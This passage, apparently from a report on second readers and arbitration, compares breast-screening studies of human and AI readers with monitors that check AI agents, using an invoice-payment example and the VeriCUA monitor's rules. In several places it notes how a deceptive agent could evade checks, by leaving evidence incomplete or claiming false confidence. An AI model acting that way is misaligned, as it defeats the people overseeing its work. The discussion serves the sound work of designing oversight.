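Arbitration reduced recalls by 18% to 41% compared with recalling everyone whom either reader flagged. The 41% comes from a four-month Italian study of a single arbiter with more than 30 years' experience, and the programme recalled all the women regardless of the arbiter's decisions. Only 12 of the 26 papers reported interval cancers, so most could not count the cancers that arbiters missed. Routine checks may not fill this gap, since Steel and Lloyd note in *Third-reading in the NHS breast screening programme* that quality assurance examines arbitration less closely than first and second readings.

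The Norwegian figures include 117 interval cancers among the 40,312 women whose flags the meetings dismissed, or 2.9 per 1,000. The published totals imply a rate of about 1.7 per 1,000 among the other women, so a flag still carries some information after a panel dismisses it.

### What the Dutch arbiters would have removed

The Dutch comparison of blinded and unblinded reading led to two further studies, both covering 84,927 mammograms. In one, mentioned earlier, a third radiologist reviewed every disagreement. In the other, *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues applied arbitration only to disagreements over findings of low suspicion. Hackney and colleagues give the results of both.

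| | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, no arbitration | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| Blinded, low-suspicion disagreements arbitrated | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| Blinded, all disagreements arbitrated | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| Unblinded, no arbitration | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Unblinded, low-suspicion disagreements arbitrated | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% |
| Unblinded, all disagreements arbitrated | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

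None of the decreases in cancers found was statistically significant. But an arbiter in this design can only cancel recalls, so every cancer dismissed is a real loss. About 30 cancers were dismissed among the women whose images were read blinded. With or without blinding, arbitrating every disagreement would have spared about 16 healthy women a recall for each cancer dismissed. Arbitrating only the low-suspicion disagreements would have spared nearly 30 healthy women per cancer dismissed. This restriction kept half of the reduction in recalls and lost much less sensitivity.

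The arbiters made all these decisions retrospectively, so their decisions affected no patients. They may have dismissed cases more freely than arbiters who would hear about an interval cancer two years after dismissing a case.

### When the second reader is an AI

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of arbitration with an AI reader. The researchers took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded 4,398, mostly because the AI could not process their images. For the rest, they paired the first reader's original decision with the decision of either the original second reader or an AI built by Google, which also employed some of the researchers.

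One centre's rules required arbitration only for disagreements, while the other's required it for every recall. Working in pairs, 22 experienced readers arbitrated the resulting 8,732 cases. Each pair looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous round, then saw the earlier readers' opinions, including boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

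The table counts every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. "Before" means that a flag from either reader counts.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
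| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the AI pairing was *non-inferior* to the human pairing, meaning the researchers could rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. But the AI pairing had lost almost all of its main advantage, which was flagging cancers that came to light later. Of the 371 such cancers, the AI pairing flagged 124 before arbitration and the human pairing flagged 51. After arbitration, the AI pairing had flagged 31 and the human pairing 21.

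The top row also shows how much arbiters vary. In practice, two human readers and the original arbiters had found all 352 of those cancers. New pairs of arbiters, given the same two opinions, dismissed 7% of them.

Replacing the second reader saved an estimated 46% of human readings, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process. Additional arbitrations offset part of this saving, rising by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate an overall saving in reading time of 36% and 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. Their published counts give about 33% and 34% under that assumption. The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, makes the same assumption and reports a saving of 32%.

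### Why panels overruled correct flags

Arbitration panels reviewed 3,124 healthy women whom the AI had flagged and correctly overruled it on 2,307. The panels also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, about one for every 25 false alarms they removed. Of these cancers, 28 appeared between screens and 52 at the next screening round, so most were hard to see.

The AI's marks explain some of the mistakes. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had boxed the wrong place, so a panel that examined the box and found nothing there had good reason to dismiss it. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also other areas. Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one correctly but not the other. For the remaining 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the panel still dismissed it. The 93 cases had an average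 of 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms may account for some of those. The panels had earlier images for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI. An area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, and the readers knew that the AI did not compare images over time. The AI also gave no reasons or confidence score. Most readers said afterwards that they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and many thought it flagged too many calcium deposits.

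Because the panels always knew which opinion came from the AI, the study cannot separate distrust of the machine from the difficulty of the images. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, has the same limitation but shows how panels treated flags from different readers. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results.

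| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled by the panel | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Panels recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. A high cancer rate among the few AI-flagged women they recalled could mean that they chose the most obvious cases. Multiplying the recall rate by the cancer rate among recalled women avoids this problem. Of the women whose cases they discussed, panels found cancer in about 1.0% of those flagged only by the AI, compared with 0.5% of those flagged by one radiologist.

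This suggests that the panels gave too little weight to the AI or too much to their colleagues. Another explanation, from Karin Dembrower's Swedish team, is that the AI flags signs that are less obvious to radiologists. The team planned to count interval cancers among the women the panels had dismissed, which would show how many cancers the panels missed.

German panels also recalled women whose mammograms a human reader had flagged but the AI had classed as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 1,905 such women, 20 of whom had cancer.

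*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, gives a more favourable picture of how people handle AI flags. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations because an AI had flagged them. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer, a rate close to the centre's usual one. They dismissed more than half of the flags after checking earlier mammograms. The readers seem to have applied their normal standard, but these figures do not show how many cancers were among the 1,290 cases they dismissed.

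### VeriCUA's rules for a verdict

A monitor for agents can apply explicit rules of evidence instead of relying on a panel's judgement. VeriCUA, the monitor built by Sun and colleagues, divides a task into requirements and gives each one a status:

- *Met.* If the monitor can inspect the machine, one attested observation of stored data is enough. On a recording, every completed pass through the evidence must find attested support.
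- *Unmet.* Separate checks must contradict the requirement. On a live machine, it takes two.
- *Unknown.* The evidence settles the matter neither way.

The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. In all other cases, VeriCUA abstains if it is checking a live machine, and falls back on its initial judgement if it has only a recording.

Judging a run a failure takes more evidence than judging it a success, probably because a check can find nothing by looking in the wrong folder but seldom finds the right note with the right text by accident. Abstention keeps this from becoming a bias towards success, because a run without attested support never passes on a live machine.

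VeriCUA reached a verdict on 82% of phone runs (95% of those verdicts were correct), 78% of desktop runs (89% correct) and 70% of runs in scientific software (92% correct). Someone still has to handle the remaining 18–30% of runs, or the developer will discard them.

Sun and colleagues also combined the verdicts from three passes of the monitor over the same runs. Their rule keeps a verdict if all the passes that reached one agree, and abstains if they conflict. The alternative was a majority vote that counted an abstention as a vote for failure. On a set of difficult phone runs, the rule marked 2 successful runs as failures, compared with about 20 for the majority vote.

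Most of this improvement comes from abstaining. The published percentages imply that there were 115 runs and that the rule left 25 undecided, 18 of which had succeeded. If those 25 count as failures, the rule matches the official result on 81% of runs, and the vote matches it on at most 80%. The rule was hardly more accurate than the vote, but it identified the runs that needed another look.

### Choosing the arbiter

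A majority vote needs at least one more model besides the agent and the monitor. If that model makes the same mistakes as the agent, the two may outvote a monitor that was right, as happened on the misleading questions described earlier. Voting works better when readers err on different cases. Hackney and colleagues cite a study in which groups of radiologists, voting without discussion, found more cancers with fewer false alarms as the groups grew.

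Using a stronger model as the arbiter is simple, but the gain may be small. When Sun and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, VeriCUA's accuracy on the hardest recordings rose from 70.4% to 73.1%. With the same change, the accuracy of a simpler monitor that checked a fixed set of screenshots fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.7%. Neither test used the stronger model as an arbiter, but the results suggest that a stronger model helps most when it can look for evidence itself.

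Arbiters can also disagree with each other. In the audit of disputed benchmark labels described earlier, the first outside model could decide 71 runs and agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of them. A second model could decide only 51 runs and agreed with VeriCUA on 34. Both worked from the agent's log and at most ten screenshots, which may be less evidence than the monitor had examined.

A fixed rule takes almost no work to apply and gives the same answer every time, but it can't detect that a particular case is unusual. Examples include blocking every payment on which two figures differ and the Dutch practice of recalling on any flag. A rule can also use a score. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an AI score on findings that radiologists had recalled. Dismissing the findings with the lowest scores would have prevented 30% of the false alarms but reduced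 sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

A person can notice, and also telephone the supplier. But people are the most expensive arbiters, and Warren and colleagues' panels show that people also discard correct flags, especially when nearly all the flags they see are false. In that study, 93% of the arbitrated cases were healthy women. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, six in seven of the monitor's flags were false, so an arbiter would face a similar imbalance.

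These options work best in sequence. A rule can first compare the figures and settle the cases where software can prove which one is right. A model with access to the scan and the stored data can then settle the remaining cases, abstaining when it lacks evidence. This leaves the fewest cases for a person to decide.

### What the arbiter should see

An arbiter needs at least the evidence that both readers had. For the invoice, that means the scan, the saved record, each reader's figure and the place on the page where each found it. The London panels looked at the images before they saw anyone's opinion, and an arbiter of agents can likewise read the total before seeing either reader's figure.

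The 93 overruled cancers suggest that a monitor should object by giving one precise location and a reason, such as "1,488.00, beside the word Total", which is easier to confirm than a page covered in boxes. If the location is wrong, the arbiter should search the rest of the page before dismissing the flag, since the AI often correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place.

Evidence that neither reader used can also help. For an invoice, the equivalent of an earlier mammogram is the purchase order or last month's bill from the same supplier. Such evidence can mislead in the same way, because an amount that matches last month's may still be wrong this month.

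It is less clear whether the arbiter should know which reader is the machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the one randomised test. Four radiologists made the final decision on 220 women after seeing a first reading by a colleague or an AI, and the researchers told them which it was for half of the cases. Knowing this raised their error-correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The radiologists also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks.

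Scepticism about the AI helped in that experiment because the AI raised many more false alarms than the human first readers. The same scepticism would have done harm in ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI's flags led to more cancers being found than a single radiologist's did. The arbiter needs to know how often each reader has been right on similar cases, not just whether the reader is an AI.

When both readers are machines, the more important label is the one that shows which of them did the work. An arbiter could receive the two figures as "reading A" and "reading B", record a decision, and only then learn which came from the agent and read the agent's reasons. Those reasons sometimes matter. For example, if the supplier's email says the customer has already paid a deposit of 248.00, 1,240.00 is the correct amount to pay. The arbiter should read the email directly, because the agent's account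 of it is only asserted evidence.

### Which way to lean when the evidence runs out

Some cases stay open whoever arbitrates. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's output is wrong, *M* the cost of letting a wrong output through, and *F* the cost of stopping a correct one. Stopping the output is cheaper on average if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose holding a correct payment costs €5 in staff time and sending a wrong one costs €60 in letters and late fees. The threshold is then 5/65, or about 8%. In the example of 10,000 outputs, 80 of the 575 flagged outputs were wrong, so without further evidence *p* is 14% and the company should hold the payment. If the agent improved until only one output in a thousand was wrong, *p* would fall to 1.6%, and the company should send an unresolved payment.

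That calculation assumes honest errors. If unresolved cases go through, a deceptive agent can benefit from leaving the evidence incomplete. Holding them removes this incentive but also penalises good work that leaves no trace. If the developer uses the verdicts as training rewards, leaving an unresolved run out of the training data is better than labelling it a failure.

### The invoice, decided

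The agent has saved 1,240.00 in the form and reported it as the invoice total. The monitor read the scan before seeing the agent's figure and recorded a subtotal of 1,240.00, tax of 248.00 and a total of 1,488.00. The task requires both that the form be saved and that the amount in it be the amount due.

A database query finds the saved record, which is attested and persistent evidence, so the first requirement is met. The query also shows that the amount is 1,240.00, but neither the query nor the agent's report can show whether that is the amount due.

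The monitor's reading of the line labelled "Total" contradicts the agent's figure. VeriCUA's rule requires a second refutation from a separate check, and ordinary software can supply one by adding the subtotal and the tax, which gives 1,488.00. If the monitor had swapped the subtotal and total labels, the figures would not add up, because 1,488.00 plus 248.00 is 1,736.00. The addition still depends on the monitor's reading of the page, so a cautious developer would also have a model from another family read the scan, or compare the total with the purchase order.

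If the supplier's email doesn't mention a deposit or credit, the second requirement isn't met and the run fails. The company stops the payment and corrects the amount to 1,488.00, and nobody has to settle the disagreement manually.

Now suppose a stain covers the tax, the total and the labels, so 1,240.00 is the only legible amount. The agent, the monitor and a third model might all report it as the total, and a vote would then approve the payment. No attested evidence shows that 1,240.00 is the amount due and nothing refutes it, so under VeriCUA's rules for a live machine, the requirement is unknown and the monitor abstains. The company holds the payment and asks the supplier for a clean copy.

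## Pairing people with AI readers and choosing what is read twice

In the invoice example, a person became involved only when the monitor abstained. Screening programmes have tested several other ways to divide the reading between people and AI, which differ mainly in when the person sees the AI's result.

| Arrangement | What the person knows when deciding | What the AI can change |
|---|---|---|
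| Independent second reader | Nothing about the AI's opinion | Whether the case goes to an arbiter |
| AI shown during the reading | The AI's marks and score | Where the person looks and what they decide |
| AI shown after a first opinion | Nothing at first, then the AI's alert | Whether the person reconsiders |
| AI decides who reads | Often how the AI sorted the case | Whether two people, one or nobody looks |

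*Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviewed 31 studies with more than two million examinations. Using AI as a second reader generally kept sensitivity the same or raised it by up to 9 percentage points, without lowering specificity. Letting AI decide who reads saved the most work, cutting the number of readings by 40–90%. The evidence does not yet support having AI read alone, partly because several major studies have not finished counting interval cancers.

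American results are another reason for caution about AI reading alone. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that an AI had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 86.3%, compared with 88.6% and 93.3% for radiologists. Counting the AI's intermediate scores as flags raised its sensitivity to 94.0%, but it would then have recalled 41.8% of the women.

### AI as an independent second reader

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, whose panels recalled few of the women flagged only by the AI, tested this arrangement in routine care. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the main result for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram without seeing each other's decisions, so the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have found.

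| Readers | Women flagged | Recalled by the panel | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When the AI replaced one radiologist, screening found 11 more cancers, a small but statistically significant increase. The radiologist and AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but the panels dismissed enough of these flags that recalls fell by 4%. Per 100,000 women, the change would mean 100,000 fewer readings by radiologists and 1,562 more panel discussions.

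The panels knew whether the radiologists had flagged each case, which probably helped them dismiss the AI's false alarms. It may also have led them to dismiss cancers that only the AI had flagged. A programme without the two radiologists would lose that information, so the AI might not be able to replace them and nearly halve recalls, even though the third row seems to show that it could. Interval cancers also can't be compared between the combinations, because a flag from any reader in the trial could lead to a recall.

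*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, by a team led by Christopher Kelly of Google Research, compares Google's AI with the original readers of 115,973 mammograms from five British services. Of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, the AI detected 54.1% and the first reader 43.7%, or 9.33 and 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describe this as a rise in the overall detection rate, but the figures are for two single readers before arbitration. The AI also raised about five more false alarms for each additional cancer it detected.

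The AI flagged 25% of interval cancers but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those. It did best with women attending for the first time, recalling 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and finding at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, it recalled more than the human readers did, probably because the readers could compare the new images with earlier ones.

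Kelly's team estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would lead to 18–20% more cancers being flagged. This estimate also counts cancers flagged before arbitration, and the London panels described earlier dismissed most of a similar gain.

### AI shown during the reading

*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with independent reading. Twenty-six radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The researchers simulated the pairs by treating a mammogram as flagged if either reader flagged it, without arbitration.

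| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| One radiologist shown the AI's marks | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and AI, independently | 91.8% | 83.0% |

Showing radiologists the AI's marks improved their sensitivity without lowering specificity. The independent pair caught more cancers but raised about twice as many false alarms, so it would need an arbiter. The session with AI always came second, at least 15 days after the first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

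In another study using the same company's AI, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists double read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When the radiologists saw the AI's marks and scores, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

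The different thresholds probably explain much of the contrast. Brancato and colleagues set the AI to flag cases readily, which made it more sensitive than the average radiologist in their study. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a stricter threshold, at which the AI flagged only 69% of the cancers. In both studies, the radiologists' results moved towards the AI's. So a developer who chooses an AI's threshold may also shift the threshold of the people who use it.

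### AI shown after a first opinion

The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* tested an alert that appears only after a radiologist has judged an examination normal but the AI has rated it highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. The other radiologist reading the examination may have flagged some of these cancers anyway.

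After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. But they chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Their first opinions were also not fully independent of the AI, because the worklist already labelled the examinations that the AI had classified as normal.

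The alert can also come after routine double reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and reviewing the AI's flags afterwards found the 11 cancers mentioned earlier.

### AI decides who reads

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach reduced the number of readings by 44%.

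*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's title, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit set in advance, but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

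Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and others may have been overdiagnosed. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of the reading rule.

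A Spanish trial went further and tested a strategy in which the AI passed low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026) compared this strategy with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, an increase of 15.2%.

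Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes the recall rate as non-inferior, but according to the trial's abstract it was not. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the programme's usual rule is to recall every woman whom either reader flags, without arbitration. This rule may have contributed to the increase.

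### Following a machine's wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

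The AI was fictitious and wrong far more often than a clinical product should be, so these figures do not measure how often automation bias occurs in practice. More recent experiments suggest that the kind of error matters. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten people read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

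The readers handled the AI's false alarms fairly well, but its misses did considerable harm. Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the AI failed to mark a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that this reduced effort left lesions undetected.

Less experienced readers may also be misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable when they read alone, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers did so for 63% in both conditions.

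There is only weak evidence that recording a first opinion protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the altered advice first followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they had already formed an opinion, they abandoned a correct one for the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, a difference of only 4 cases in 180. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because some radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake unaided.

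Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. They may work less well in practice. The researchers altered the AI's recommendations, but the heatmaps presumably still reflected its original analysis, whereas an AI that made a real mistake might produce a heatmap that supports it. The session with heatmaps also came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice.

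In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 among students). These losses are much smaller than those in Dratsch's experiment, so giving an opinion before seeing the AI's may help somewhat, although the tasks and readers were different. The first opinion also leaves a record for the arbiter.

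### People who check VLM outputs

None of these experiments tested a clerk checking an agent's work, but the arrangements are similar. A clerk who opens the scan with 1,240.00 already in the payment field is like a radiologist who sees the AI's advice first. An "all clear" from a monitor resembles a mammogram without marks, the case where readers missed the most cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the untested concern that fluent text makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. An agent's detailed explanation of where it found the total could have that effect.

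The payment software can instead take the clerk through the four steps suggested earlier for a monitor. The clerk types the total from the scan into an empty field before seeing the agent's figure or the monitor's verdict.

A warning that the agent makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

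The clerk may also become less careful if nearly every invoice is correct. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancer was common. Reading without AI from a list where half the women had cancer, they found 81% of the cancers but raised many more false alarms than the original readers of the same images, who found 61%. Sending a clerk only the riskier invoices could therefore improve attention as well as save time. But Wolfe points out that removing half of the cases from screening would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%, which may be too small a change to affect readers.

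### When a second reading is worth its cost

A second reading is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the reading and its false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *s* the second reader's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate. Let *M* be the harm avoided by catching an error, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *c* the cost of the reading. The output should have a second reading if

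*psM* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

In the earlier payment example, *M* was €60 and *F* was €5. Suppose the second reader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. If a monitor costs €0.05 per invoice, it is worth using when more than about 0.6% of invoices are wrong. A clerk who is equally accurate but costs €1 per invoice is worth using above 2.6%. At an error rate of 1%, the company should use the monitor but not the clerk. For invoices where an error would cost €600, the clerk's threshold falls to about 0.3%, so the clerk should read those too.

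If another reader has already checked the output, *p* is the chance that an error remains, and *s* is the share of remaining errors that the new reader would catch. Both are usually lower than they were for the first check.

The German study shows how uneven the benefit of reading can be. The table covers the women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI when reading the examination.

| | AI labelled normal | Not labelled normal |
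|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Examinations per cancer found | 7,745 | 64 |
| Healthy women recalled per cancer found | 94 | 5 |

Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read an examination labelled normal. With two readings per examination, they spent about 170 hours for every cancer they found in that group, compared with 11 to 16 hours for each cancer added by the second reader in the Dutch study described earlier. The German researchers estimated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher.

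The AI's score threshold determines how many examinations go unread. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an early feasibility study, skipping the lowest-scoring 17% of examinations excluded 1% of the cancers that radiologists would have found, and skipping 47% excluded 7%.

### Why the checked model should not choose

To apply the cost rule, the developer needs an estimate of *p* for each output. The agent's own confidence is easy to obtain, but it can be high even for the errors that most need checking. An agent that invents a total for a missing scan may be just as confident as one that read the total from a scan. Zhang's examples showed that models can be highly confident and still wrong. A deceptive agent could also avoid checks by claiming to be certain.

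Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices and makes 100 errors. It reports doubts about 1,000 invoices, which contain 28 of the errors, and claims a 0.1% chance of error on each of the rest. The other 9,000 contain 72 errors, a rate of 0.8%. That rate is high enough to justify running the monitor on them, but the company relies on the agent's claim and skips them. The monitor catches about 22 errors among the doubtful invoices and would have caught about 58 more among those skipped. The company's records then show errors only where the agent expressed doubt, which makes its confidence look reliable.

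Low confidence is still a good reason to add a reading, but an agent's confidence shouldn't be used to skip one. That decision should rely on facts the agent doesn't control, such as the size of the payment, whether the supplier is new, and whether the upload log shows that the scan arrived. A separate model can also estimate the risk, though it may share the agent's errors.

The company should also have someone check a random sample of the invoices it considers low-risk. A 5% sample of the 9,000 would contain 450 invoices. A reader with 80% sensitivity would find about three errors in it on average. If the agent's claim were true, the reader would average only one error in every three such samples. Under the cost rule, catching the errors in these invoices might not justify reading them, but the sample also tests the estimate of *p* that the rule depends on.

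Elías-Cabot and colleagues could measure the effect of leaving examinations unread only because radiologists still read all of them for the other strategy. A programme that stopped reading them would have to wait for interval cancers to learn what it missed. A company may never learn of its errors, since an overpaid supplier may not complain. The sampling also has to continue, because a group that was low-risk when the company set its rule can change, as Google's AI did when the researchers moved it from old mammograms to new ones.

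## Testing whether the second reader works

If a monitor accepts a month of invoices without an objection, either the agent made no mistakes or the monitor missed all the mistakes it made. The monitor's log looks the same in both cases. To tell which happened, the company needs a source other than the two readers for the correct answers on at least some of the invoices.

### How screening programmes find their misses

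Screening programmes find out whether a reading was correct mainly by waiting to see if cancer is diagnosed later. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Christopher Kelly's team counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram, which covers the three years until a woman's next appointment and three more months in case it is late. The team classed a woman as healthy only if a later screen was also normal. Local records of interval cancers were incomplete, so the researchers added known cases until each service's rate matched its rate in the national records.

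The 115,973 women had 2,001 cancers. Doctors found 876 of these at the original screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next screen. The sensitivity of Google's AI was 54.1%, as given earlier, when the researchers counted all of these cancers, and 91.3% when they counted only those found at the original screen. The higher figure excludes every cancer that the human readers did not detect at that screen. Some of those were not yet visible, so the AI's sensitivity to visible cancers is probably between the two figures.

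*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* calls this problem *verification bias*. Doctors investigate the women whom radiologists recall. If only the AI flags a cancer, nobody looks for it at the time, and the flag counts as a false alarm unless the cancer surfaces later. The radiologists' decisions therefore help determine the answers the study scores them against.

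Agreement between readers is a worse substitute for follow-up. Two readers who mark every mammogram as normal agree perfectly but detect no cancer, and even careful readers often miss the same cancers.

### Follow-up for AI outputs

A company can check its invoice monitor in three ways. It can wait for outcomes, such as a supplier's reminder that 248.00 is still unpaid. It can compare each payment with the supplier's statement or the purchase order, which is faster but works only where such records exist. Or it can have an expert review a random sample of the outputs the monitor accepted, which can reveal any kind of error the expert can recognise.

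Random samples contain few errors, which makes the monitor's sensitivity hard to estimate. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the monitor caught 80 errors and accepted 9,425 outputs, 20 of them wrong. An expert who reviewed 1,000 of the accepted outputs at random would find about two errors. Scaling that up to all 9,425 gives an estimate of 19 misses and a sensitivity of 80 / (80 + 19), or 81%. But the expert could easily find none or four by chance, and the estimate would then be 100% or 68%.

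### Planted cases

Testers can learn more from each case by using known errors. Every reader in British breast screening must take part in PERFORMS, which supplies a test set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The organisers choose difficult mammograms and mark each cancer's position using the biopsy report.

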